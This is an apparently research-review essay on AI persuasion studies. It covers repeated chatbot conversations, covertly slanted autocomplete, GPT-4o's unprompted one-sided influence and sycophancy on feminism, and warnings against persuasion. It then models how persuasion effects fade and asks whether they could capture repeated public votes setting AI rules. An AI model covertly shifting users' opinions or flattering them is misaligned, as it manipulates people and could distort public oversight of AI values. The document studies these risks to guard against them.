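For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults in spring 2025. Each person talked with the same model once a week for four weeks about a single topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). The researchers instructed the models to point out fallacies in the person's opening message and stay on topic, but did not give them a side to argue. After each session, participants rated how strongly they still held their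 initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and found that most people's ratings stayed close to where they began. Ratings typically changed by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next, and people who were highly convinced after the first session rarely became much less so. People who trusted language models more reported larger changes of opinion.

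The title overstates the findings. The study had no untreated group, and participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so it could not measure the effect of that conversation or the total effect of all four. It found little sign that conviction kept falling over the following three weeks. Participants also estimated their own change of opinion, and people who trust AI may be more willing to credit it with changing their minds. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 remained, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

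*Whale You Go Green* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a control group with no conversation, a text chatbot or one of four speaking avatars: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Participants then chose one product from each of four pairs. In every pair, one product had less packaging than the other. Compared with no conversation, the avatars raised the number of low-packaging choices by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four. The text chatbot made no difference.

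About two months later, 287 people chose products again and then had a booster session. Before the booster, only the beluga group still chose clearly more low-packaging products than the untreated group, by 0.66 choices (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10). The booster had no detectable effect in any group, although half of the beluga group had already chosen the low-packaging product every time and could not improve.

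The beluga group's lead had been 0.49 choices after the first session, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that it grew. The researchers had also run an extra session between the two measurements, and a technical fault left usable records of it for only 142 people. The later lead therefore combines, in unknown proportions, what lasted from the first conversation and what the second one added. Returning participants who had no conversation also went from 1.98 low-packaging choices to 2.71 over the two months, perhaps because repeating the task suggested which answer the researchers had in mind.

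A smaller study suggests that people keep following a chatbot's good advice over repeated sessions. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. GPT-4o argued for the correct answer, and accuracy rose by 22, 15 and 26 percentage points in the three sessions. In the quiz with cash prizes, by contrast, people who had resisted a wrong answer from Claude were less likely to follow its later advice.

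When participants judged news items they hadn't seen before, without help and straight after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues suspect growing dependence on the AI, but the study had no comparison group that judged the same number of items without it, so tiredness or harder items could also explain the fall.

The tiny effect in Kalla's eight-week field experiment is a good reason to doubt that the effects of repeated exposure simply add up, although people may pay less attention to covert messages than to conversations they start themselves. To measure accumulation properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to no conversation, one or several, and survey everyone on the same later date. Neither Talk2AI nor the climate experiment did this.

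### Writing assistants with a slant

A model can influence people without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to write in favour of social media for some people and against it for others. They call this influence latent persuasion because the model makes some opinions easier to express than others without openly arguing with the user.

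*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) found that people with a slanted writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards. The experiment used a strong slant, to find out what was possible, and a subject on which few people have entrenched views, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary writing assistant.

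The same group then tested more contentious issues in two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the AI's position (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, and *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

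Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points out of 100. If that secondhand figure is right, biased autocomplete shifted opinions about as much as many chatbots that openly argued for a position.

According to the same summary, attitudes shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, so the shift can't be due only to people coming to believe what they have written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism. People who write with AI spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time evaluating and elaborating on the ones it suggests. Someone who rejects a suggestion about deterrence has still spent time thinking about deterrence instead of wrongful convictions.

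In consultations that invite written comments, a slanted assistant can change both the comment someone submits and how that person votes later.

### Models that nobody told to persuade

Researchers had given the writing assistants a slant. A stricter test of unprompted influence uses a model without one added by researchers. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. Before and after, the 616 participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (had not gone far enough) to 10 (had gone too far). One group talked with a model that had no assigned opinion. For two other groups, the model had instructions to hold one of the two positions if it was tenable, but not to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

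| Model's instructions | Shift compared with control (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| No assigned opinion | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

With no assigned opinion, GPT-4o shifted people's views in one direction. When instructed to defend the opposite view, it shifted them about as far in the other direction. The model instructed to defend "not far enough" introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and usually engaged with the reasons people gave. The model instructed to defend "too far" changed the subject more often and engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it.

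Frantzi and colleagues attribute this difference to a leaning that GPT-4o acquired in training. They acknowledge that the topic could also explain it, if widely accepted arguments are easier to find for one side. Participants may also have felt that one answer was more respectable, especially after discussing it aloud. The study covered only one topic and one model, which has since been retired, so it can't show which explanation is right.

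Sycophancy doesn't seem to have been responsible. Another AI model classified 98% of the conversations with no assigned opinion as sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o supported the user's view or disagreed only very mildly. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change, but people who experienced it found the conversation more enjoyable and more persuasive.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, covered far more topics and asked whether unprompted influence is good or bad. They compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens gives opinions on proposals before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. The researchers took the 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States and had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok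 4, about either those proposals or travel.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The association was statistically significant for both general political questions (p = 0.02) and questions about AI (p = 0.01), but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial.

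A matching direction only modestly supports that conclusion, because a model could push people the same way as a deliberative poll but much too far, or with worse reasons. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the conversations with AI left it unchanged. Talking with people who disagree may bring the parties together, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't provide that.

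Half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* came from a poll on how chatbots should behave, including which sources they should use and how human they should seem. Organisers of a procedure for setting AI values would ask much the same questions. Of the people who discussed these topics with a model, 44% said it had changed their views. The six models' effects did not differ reliably on any of the 12 topics. Participants who consult a chatbot before a vote on AI may therefore all shift their views in the same direction, even if they use rival companies' products and no one intends to influence them.

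Participants can't reliably report whether a chatbot influenced them. In the voice experiment, people found the three versions of GPT-4o about equally persuasive, although one had moved opinions more than twice as far as the others. Most users of the slanted autocomplete didn't notice the slant. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people noticed only a small part of the convergence between their opinions and a chatbot's.

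### Attention and cost outside surveys

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. A paid experiment guarantees that participants receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate both.

The research began with two survey experiments. In December 2024, 5,198 Americans watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, or discussed that policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who returned, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human.

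Those figures imply that a little over half of each effect lasted five weeks, somewhat more than in the UK experiments. But the share of people who supported the college fees policy rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was about 5 points higher five weeks later, so less than 40% of that increase lasted. Both estimates of how much lasted are rough, because they use the full sample's immediate effect.

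In the second experiment, 5,267 people either talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds on one of three issues. The advertisements were at least as persuasive as the chatbot, which contradicts Vargiu and Nai's view that AI persuasion is on a different scale from advertising. The chatbot's modest result may be due to its instructions, which were to listen, show compassion and build rapport. It wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation. In the later UK experiments, this style, modelled on deep canvassing, was less persuasive than supplying many facts.

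Chen and colleagues then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to find out what it costs to get people to talk to a political chatbot. When the advertisement offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it, fewer than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers compared three ways of recruiting people with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
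|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because of the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement keeps 1% of its survey effect in the real world, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At the median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot estimates, and a campaign in 2025 would have had little financial reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbots.

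Opposing messages would weaken the effect further. In most of these experiments, each participant heard from one persuader and nobody argued the other side. During an election, a rival campaign can advertise against the chatbot's position or run its own chatbot, and the opposing effects would partly cancel out.

A consultation on AI lacks much of this protection, because nobody has to pay for its participants' attention. The remaining cost is running the model, which Chen and colleagues put at about five cents per conversation, so one conversation with each of the roughly 1,000 people in Anthropic's 2023 consultation would cost about $50. If the effect were again 5 percentage points, each changed opinion would cost about $1. Technical questions about a chatbot's behaviour are also less likely than an election to attract an organised opponent who answers each argument.

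### Warnings and suspected bias

People can also resist persuasion by language models. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some participants, before they talked with a model, that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade and that a model may present only one side of an issue. The two experiments had 3,208 American participants. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second.

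Across the experiments combined, the warning reduced opinion change by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). On a 100-point scale, the reduction was about 2 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The percentage and point estimates probably weight the experiments and topics differently, and the 8.4 is itself very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warning clearly helped, but it is less certain that it cut opinion change by half.

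The true protection from a warning could also be larger. The models almost always argued against the participant's starting position, so some of the change without a warning would have been ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale. A warning can't prevent that drift, so it must have removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

Telling people which side the model would argue for worked no better than the general warning. Neither warning significantly lowered trust in AI overall, which matters to organisers who want participants to keep using a chatbot for explanations.

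Suspicion of political bias has a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model argued for the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

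| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0-to-4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Light claim of bias | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong claim of bias | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% with no message to 22% with the strong one. People who had read the strong message stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards, unlike the people who read Orchinik and Rand's general warning.

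The chatbot in this experiment was correcting mistakes, so people who resisted it stayed wrong more often. A group could use the same method to keep participants in a consultation from hearing good arguments, by accusing the organisers' chatbot of working for the other side. Neither experiment tested whether suspicion helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes, lead researcher Sterling Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. A likely reason is that autocomplete users just accept or ignore half-finished sentences, whereas people in a debate can see each argument and answer it. Organisers worried about slanted assistants would do better to provide a text box without suggestions, though they can't stop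 people from writing their comments elsewhere.

Both warning experiments showed the message immediately before a single conversation. People who use a chatbot every day would see it hundreds of times and might soon start to ignore it. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the warning over many sessions and measure whether the tenth warning protects people as well as the first.

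## How fast the effects fade and what repetition could add

None of the studies with repeated sessions could measure whether the effects of several conversations add up. Follow-ups of single conversations allow a rough estimate, because the total depends on how much of each conversation's effect remains when the next one takes place. Political scientists studied the same problem for advertisements and doorstep campaigning long before there were persuasive language models.

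### Advertisements, opinion pieces and doorstep conversations

The effect of campaign advertising seems to wear off within days. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) studied about $2 million of advertising in early 2006 for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. They randomly varied when the ads started in different parts of the state and how often they ran on television, and tracked opinion with a telephone poll. Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the television ads ran, according to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

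Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found a similar pattern in political advertising. They matched daily advertising volumes to surveys of about 12,000 people before the 2000 US presidential election and 3,002 people before the 2006 midterms. In the presidential race, half of an advertisement's effect was gone after about four days, but a little of it lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half was gone within one or two days, and they found no lasting effect. They did not randomise the advertising, so other campaign activity may have influenced these estimates.

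That small lasting effect adds up when advertising is continuous. Hill and colleagues calculated what would happen if one candidate showed each household two advertisements a day for six weeks while the rival showed one. In the presidential race, the final week's advertisements would add 1.9 percentage points to the candidate's support, and the previous five weeks' advertisements would add another 2.1. In the 2006 races, the final week would add 4.9 points and the previous five weeks almost nothing.

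Short-lived opinion changes also affected real votes. In county results from 2000, Hill and colleagues found that an advertisement shown on the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of one shown in the preceding six weeks.

The effects of conversations between people can last longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that one doorstep conversation of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months (The Monkey Cage, *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?*, 2016). They had helped expose an earlier study of doorstep persuasion as fabricated, and ran this experiment to test the idea themselves.

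*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports later experiments, with 6,869 voters, on what made such conversations work. Canvassers who exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them improved attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect.

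The canvassers' effect lasted, but at 0.08 standard deviations it was small. On a 0-to-100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30, it equals 2.4 points, close to the 1.9 points that remained of AI's effect on policy opinions after a median of ten months.

Written arguments fall somewhere between advertisements and canvassing in how long their effects last. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading an opinion piece moved policy attitudes by about half a point on a 7-point scale, or roughly 8 points out of 100, and that some effect remained a month later. Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, describe such effects as falling by about half over ten days, then staying level for up to a month.

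Hill and colleagues explain this flattening with two ways of forming an opinion. Some people adjust their overall view as they hear an argument and keep the new view after forgetting the argument. Others form an opinion only when asked, from whatever they happen to remember, so the change fades as they forget the argument. Most people seem to do the second most of the time, which would produce a large effect that fades quickly and a small one that lasts.

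An experiment by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman fits this account. They gave people strong arguments about urban growth. According to Hill and colleagues, most of the resulting change in opinion had gone 21 days later, except in a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through.

### The follow-ups of AI conversations

The next table lists the main follow-ups to experiments with language models, in order of delay. "Points" are out of 100, and "SD" means standard deviations.

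| Topic and study | Delay | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (Crabtree and colleagues) | 1 week | 4.1 points | 1.6 points | 39% |
| Deontological score (Lyu and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 0.88 SD | 0.50 SD | 57% |
| Utilitarian score (Lyu and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 1.00 SD | 0.83 SD | 83% |
| Intellectual humility (Mahjabin and Baten) | 2 weeks | 0.19 on a 1-to-7 scale | 0.19 | 100% |
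| UK policies, first conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| UK policies, second conversation (same study) | 1 month | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 42% |
| US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | Over 1 month | 2 to 3 points | Unclear | 26% to 34% |
| College fees for immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a 1-to-5 scale | 0.21 | 58% |
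| Antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb and colleagues) | 5 to 6 weeks | 13.1 points | Not comparable | 49% |
| Conspiracy theory of the person's choice (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | 16.8 points | 12.7 points | 76% |
| Sale of kidneys (Sheen) | 18 weeks | 0.42 SD | 0.13 SD | 31% |
| UK policies, AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 15% |
| UK policies, human persuaders (same study) | Median 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

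These percentages were not all calculated the same way. The 49% for antisemitic theories and the 34% for candidates are regression estimates. The 76% for conspiracy theories is a pessimistic estimate from data that the researchers have since corrected, and the 58% for college fees was calculated using the immediate effect in the full original sample.

Retention tends to be lower after longer delays, but the studies also differ in topic, model and method, so the column doesn't show how any one effect fades. Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better over two months than changes in feelings about transgender people did over one week. Sheen's experiment on kidney sales, however, measured the same change several times. About 62% of the effect was left after one week, 33% after seven weeks and 31% after 18 weeks. Nearly all the fading happened in the first seven weeks, although the sample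 was too small to distinguish the effects at seven and 18 weeks from zero.

### Why a constant rate of fading does not fit

The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same share of what is left every month. The midpoint of the two UK results is that 39% of the effect remains after one month. At that rate, 15% (0.39 × 0.39) would remain after two months, 6% after three, and less than 0.01% after ten. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points after ten months.

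The September 2026 follow-up found that about 15% of the effect remained after ten months (the paper gives 14%, presumably from unrounded figures). The confidence interval is wide, but even its lower end, 3%, is hundreds of times what would remain at a constant rate of decay. Uncertainty about the first month doesn't explain the gap either. If 51% had remained after one month, the highest figure plausible given the UK data, a constant rate would still leave only 0.1% after ten. For 15% to remain after ten months, the effect would have to keep 83% of its size each month, about twice what the UK experiments found.

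About 69% of the 4,055 people in the three policy experiments answered the follow-up after ten months. Even if everyone else had gone fully back to their old opinion, about 1.3 points would be left, or 10% of the original effect, whereas a constant rate of fading would have left practically nothing. The follow-up could still be biased, since the researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance and some participants didn't return.

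A more natural explanation is that people differ. Suppose each person's change of mind fades at a constant rate, but quickly for some and hardly at all for others. The average then falls fast while the first group forgets, and levels off when most of the remaining change is in the second group. The same would happen if everyone forgot the details of a conversation quickly but kept a general impression for years.

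Two simple curves can describe such a pattern. Each gives the share of the effect that remains *t* months after the conversation.

The first treats the effect as a lasting remainder plus a part that fades fast. The remainder is 1.9 / 12.9 = 14.7%, so the fading part starts at 85.3%. To reach 39% in total after one month, the fading part must fall to 39 − 14.7 = 24.3%, which means that it keeps 24.3 / 85.3 = 28.5% of its size each month:

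share remaining = 0.147 + 0.853 × 0.285^*t*

By the tenth month the fading part has practically vanished and the curve is flat.

The alternative is a power law, in which fading slows down continually but never stops. Here the share falls by the same factor whenever the time since the conversation increases tenfold. Between one month and ten it falls from 39% to 14.7%, a factor of 0.38, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.42:

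share remaining = 0.39 × *t*^−0.42

This formula gives more than 100% for the first three days, so it makes sense only for later times.

Both curves pass through the two measurements, but this is no evidence for either, because each has two adjustable numbers. Hill and colleagues had far more data and still could not determine which curve describes how the effects of advertising fade. A power law fitted the 2000 presidential race slightly better, while a constant rate fitted the 2006 races slightly better. From the same 2000 data, they estimated that an advertisement lost half its effect in 11 days if the rate was constant, but in only two days if fading followed a power law.

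### Twelve monthly conversations

Suppose someone talks with a persuasive chatbot about the same policy once a month for a year, each conversation raises their agreement by 12.9 points (the immediate effect in the expert comparison), and the effects add. Just after the twelfth conversation, its effect is still at full strength, while the effect of the eleventh has had one month to fade and that of the first has had eleven. The total effect is therefore 12.9 points multiplied by the sum of the shares that remain after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11 months.

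- **Constant rate:** the shares are 1, 0.39, 0.39² and so on. They add up to (1 − 0.39¹²) / (1 − 0.39) = 1.64, and 12.9 × 1.64 is about 21 points.
- **Lasting remainder:** the twelve remainders add up to 12 × 0.147 = 1.76. The fading parts add up to about 0.853 / (1 − 0.285) = 1.19. Together they make 2.96, and 12.9 × 2.96 is about 38 points.
- **Power law:** the latest conversation counts as 1. The other eleven add 0.39 × (1 + 2^−0.42 + … + 11^−0.42) = 0.39 × 5.92 = 2.31. The sum is 3.31, and 12.9 × 3.31 is about 43 points.

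| | Constant rate | Lasting remainder | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share left after 1 month | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Share left after 3 months | 6% | 17% | 25% |
| Share left after 10 months | 0.01% | 15% | 15% |
| Total just after the twelfth conversation (points) | 21 | 38 | 43 |
| Total six months after the twelfth conversation (points) | 0.1 | 23 | 22 |

If the effect fades at a constant rate, the total reaches 20.7 points at the fourth conversation and then hardly grows, because each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one. With either of the other curves, the total is still growing by nearly 2 points a month at the end of the year.

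The difference grows once the conversations stop. After six months without any, a constant rate of decay would leave no measurable effect, while the other two curves would leave more than 20 points. The 1.9 points that lasted after a single conversation look negligible on their own, but such lasting effects would account for almost all of what might remain after a year of conversations.

### Why these totals are not forecasts

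The two measurements behind the curves come from different experiments. The one-month figure is for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the ten-month figure is for newer models that moved opinions further. In the UK experiments, the extra persuasion from holding a conversation instead of reading a message had mostly faded after a month. If the extra persuasion from newer models fades as quickly, less than 39% of their effect would remain after one month, and all three totals would be too high.

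The ten-month figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Recalculating the total with those two values gives 25 to 51 points if the effect fades to a lasting remainder, and 27 to 55 points if it follows a power law.

The exact formula also matters. The power law that Hill and colleagues used measures time in days and adds one, so it starts at exactly 100%. When fitted only to the 39% remaining at one month, it has an exponent of 0.27 and predicts that 21% remains after ten months, which is within the confidence interval. It would put the total at about 50 points.

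The rating scale's ceiling matters more if a few people keep the whole change than if everyone keeps part of it. If everyone keeps 15% of every change, a person who starts at 50 could in principle reach 88 or 93, which is below the scale's maximum of 100. But if 15% of people keep the whole change and everyone else loses it, twelve conversations would have to move each of them by 155 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. If they started at 50, they could add at most 7 points to the overall average, instead of the 23 points in the simple calculation. The total after the twelfth conversation would then be about 23 points instead of 38, little more than with a constant rate. The follow-up's average doesn't reveal which case is closer to the truth.

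Repeated arguments probably lose force as well. Jeong and colleagues review earlier experiments on partisan news. In one, a second exposure polarised people further, but by less than the first. In another, repetition may have added nothing to the effect of a single exposure. A chatbot could delay this loss of force by using new arguments each month, but it would presumably run out of its best ones.

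Halving the effect of later conversations shows how much this matters. Every conversation after the first could have half the first one's effect, or each could have half the effect of the one before.

| Total just after the twelfth conversation (points) | Constant rate | Lasting remainder | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation adds 12.9 | 21 | 38 | 43 |
| Every conversation after the first adds 6.45 | 11 | 20 | 22 |
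| Each conversation adds half as much as the one before | 0.03 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

If each conversation adds half as much as the one before, opinion is furthest from its starting point just after the first conversation, then drifts back even as the conversations continue. The other eleven would only slightly increase the change that remains. If every later conversation instead has half the effect of the first, repetition can still build up a large change. No experiment with chatbots has established which of these is more realistic.

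The calculation also leaves out opponents, and competing arguments can offset one another, as Jeong and colleagues note, citing Chong and Druckman. Timing may matter as much as the number of arguments. In an experiment by Mitchell (2012) that Hill and colleagues describe, people learned one new position of a fictitious candidate each week, and each new position overrode the effect of the earlier ones on their ratings of the candidate. If people treat policy arguments the same way, an opponent who speaks last could undo much of the effect of a year of conversations.

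### An experiment that would tell the curves apart

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk with AI, and they call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Researchers would need to measure how the effect of one conversation fades separately from how the effects of several combine.

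To measure fading, they could give everyone one conversation, either persuasive or neutral, and randomly assign each person a date for a single follow-up. Asking the same people again and again would be cheaper, but each survey might remind them of the conversation. For an initial effect of 12.9 points, the three curves predict these remaining effects:

| Time since the conversation | Constant rate | Lasting remainder | Power law |
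|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8.1 points | 7.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 3 months | 0.8 points | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 months | 0.0 points | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 24 months | 0.0 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Another follow-up at ten months would be a good test of the constant rate but could not distinguish between the other two curves, which were constructed to agree at that time. A follow-up at three months would be more informative, but the lasting remainder and the power law differ by only 1 point then. Judging by the precision of the UK follow-up, detecting that difference reliably would take about 16,000 returning participants.

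To measure whether the effects of persuasion accumulate, researchers could invite people to twelve monthly sessions and vary how many are persuasive. One group would hear the case for a policy every month, another only in the first month, a third only in the last, and a control group would discuss neutral topics throughout. Everyone would then rate the policy after the final session and again six months later. Between sessions, a second chatbot could argue the opposite side to half of each group, to measure how much of the effect remains after people hear counterarguments.

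Jeong and colleagues tried something similar with news articles and concluded that it was hardly feasible. The second wave of their experiment had 4,886 people, but those who had to read assigned articles both times were spread over nine combinations. The estimated effect of reading two Fox News articles could have been anywhere from about −5 to nearly 6 times the effect of reading one. They calculated that a reliable test would need at least 12,146 people with three groups and 36,439 with all nine, even if the second article worked as well as the first.

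Chatbot conversations are more promising for testing repetition because they have larger effects. One Fox News article shifted attitudes by only about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas a chatbot effect of 12.9 points is about 0.43 standard deviations if answers have a standard deviation of 30. The harder problem is keeping participants for a year. Talk2AI kept fewer than a third of the people who registered, although it lasted only four weeks. In a year-long experiment, people who dislike hearing the same case every month would have the most reason to leave the group that hears it most often, and their leaving would make repetition look more persuasive than it is.

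## Whether fading effects could capture a slow, repeated value-setting procedure

If a group sets rules for an AI system through several votes over a year, the effect of any one conversation has time to fade. Whether this protects the result depends on how the votes become rules. So far, companies and public bodies have mostly consulted people only once.

### Exercises since 2023

The best-documented case is the public constitution that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report that its 1,002 participants had to vote on up to 30 existing statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each (the published average of 34 seems to be votes per statement). Moderators cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275, and the researchers kept those with broad agreement.

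The result applied only to an experimental model. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the commercial Claude continued to follow a constitution that employees had written. Neither account mentions a second vote.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible replies to each prompt and explaining their ranking. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the existing rules. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and company reviewers adopted some and deferred or rejected others. The researchers did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

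In other exercises, people gave their views before and after a discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one about generative AI with Meta, according to the lab's parent centre, Stanford CDDRL. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another, on a Colorado law that regulates automated decisions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also involved Microsoft, PayPal and other companies. Stanford FSI, the centre's parent institute, quoted an organiser who expected more companies to join the next forum later in 2026.

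European organisers have held their own discussions about AI. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, used an online discussion to draft a rulebook for AI in public services. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from French-speaking Switzerland.

The Global Dialogues programme is the closest thing to a repeated procedure. It held six rounds in 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*. Participants join sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, according to the same organisation's *Global Dialogues*.

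| Exercise | Date | Participants | When people gave their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution (Anthropic) | 2023 | 1,002 | Once |
| Meta forum on generative AI | 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Before and after discussion |
| Model Spec (OpenAI) | Published August 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Once |
| Finnish AI rulebook | September 2025 | Nearly 6,500 | During one online discussion |
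| US poll on AI regulation | October 2025 | 254 | Before and after discussion |
| Industry forum on AI agents | November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | At one forum |
| Swiss citizens' assembly | November 2025 | 40 | At one assembly |
| Global Dialogues | 2025 | Over 10,000 in more than 70 countries | Six rounds |

The "before and after" exercises measure how a discussion changes opinion, but participants give their second answer while the discussion is still fresh. The Global Dialogues repeat the consultation, but not necessarily with the same people. No exercise in the table seems to have had the same people answer the same question months apart and made a rule depend on both answers. The slow, repeated procedure is therefore still mostly a proposal, and any judgement about how well it would resist persuasion has to combine the experimental results with assumptions about its design.

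### What capture would take

A persuasive chatbot is not enough to capture such a procedure. The outcome depends on three separate questions:

- Can someone move opinion far enough on the date of a decision?
- Can they keep it there until the next decision?
- Does the procedure turn a brief shift into a lasting rule?

The experiments provide good evidence about shifting people's opinions on a single date, at least among those who sit through a conversation. There is much weaker evidence about keeping opinions shifted, because most follow-ups came after only one conversation. Whether a shift becomes a lasting rule also depends on voting thresholds, review dates and who has the final say. No persuasion experiment has varied any of these.

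### The case that fading protects

AI's effect on policy opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. If someone wins a vote with a single campaign, most of that advantage will be gone by a second vote ten months later. The second vote therefore protects even against a campaign that nobody noticed.

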